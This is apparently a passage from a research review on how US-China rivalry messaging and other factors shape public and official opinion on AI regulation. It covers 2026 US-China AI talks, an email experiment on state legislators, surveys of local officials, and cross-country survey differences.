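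After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, reported in September that the next round would be in November. The September summit also produced the channel for AI incidents, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

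"Cooperation with China on AI" can therefore mean technical talks that Trump has agreed to or global rules that he rejects. MacCarthy and Schonander favor the talks but want them to remain an exchange of information and not aim for a binding treaty. In a 2026 survey, a Republican who supports "cooperation" may be endorsing Trump's diplomacy, while one who opposes it may be thinking of Xi's proposals. Survey questions now need to specify which kind of cooperation they mean.

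Repeating the 2018 experiment with its original wording would still be useful. It would show whether the same texts affect a more worried public differently, though not which change since 2018 caused any difference.

### Legislators and local officials

The race argument could shape policy by persuading a few hundred officials, even if most voters ignore it. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on US state legislators at work. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 legislators, randomly varying the message. Some emails told a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China or about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and the control emails only described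 the think tank.

Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the control group to click on a link or sign up for a webinar on AI. Emails about economic and geopolitical issues did no better than emails about ethical and social ones with either Republicans or Democrats. This casts some doubt on the idea, suggested by Marc Andreessen's account of conversations in Washington, that raising China is uniquely effective with policymakers. But clicking on a link shows interest rather than agreement, and an email may work quite differently from a private conversation with a wealthy investor.

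Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 2023, with just over 500 responses each year. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes of the 18-point overall rise, but it is almost three times the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement. A major event may change officials' views more than any message about AI does.

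These officials were least sure about the subjects most relevant to the race argument. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts or the chance of a war between great powers, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. This uncertainty could make officials easier to persuade, or lead them to follow their party's national leaders.

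Neither study included members of Congress, who would vote on a national regulator. The elite respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment are a poor substitute because the researchers did not select them for holding office. It remains unknown how a rivalry message affects the policy views of the officials who would set national AI rules.

### Readers in Europe and China

People in different countries already hold different views of AI. Rice and Wu, in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The share who considered AI good for society ranged from 43.4% to 84.5% across these economies. In the most optimistic ones, a ceiling effect could limit how much a message about AI's benefits changes opinion.

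Effects can differ even between European countries. Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar across the three countries, but the balanced and pessimistic statements each raised demand for intervention by about eight points more in Italy than in Germany. Both gaps are more than two and a half times their standard error. They are the largest of several possible comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated them. They are still a reason not to assume that an American result would hold in Germany.

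A rivalry message means different things to readers in different countries. A German who reads that the United States must stay ahead of China sees a race between two other countries, and may conclude that Europe should catch up, side with the Americans or write rules for both. A Chinese reader sees their own country presented as the threat.

Lee and colleagues found that reminding Chinese internet users of their country's rivalry with the United States made them more willing to share their data with companies. Nobody appears to have tested whether such reminders change Chinese support for AI safety rules or for an agreement with the United States. Researchers could run matched experiments in both countries, with each text naming the other country as the competitor, though social pressure could again affect the Chinese answers.
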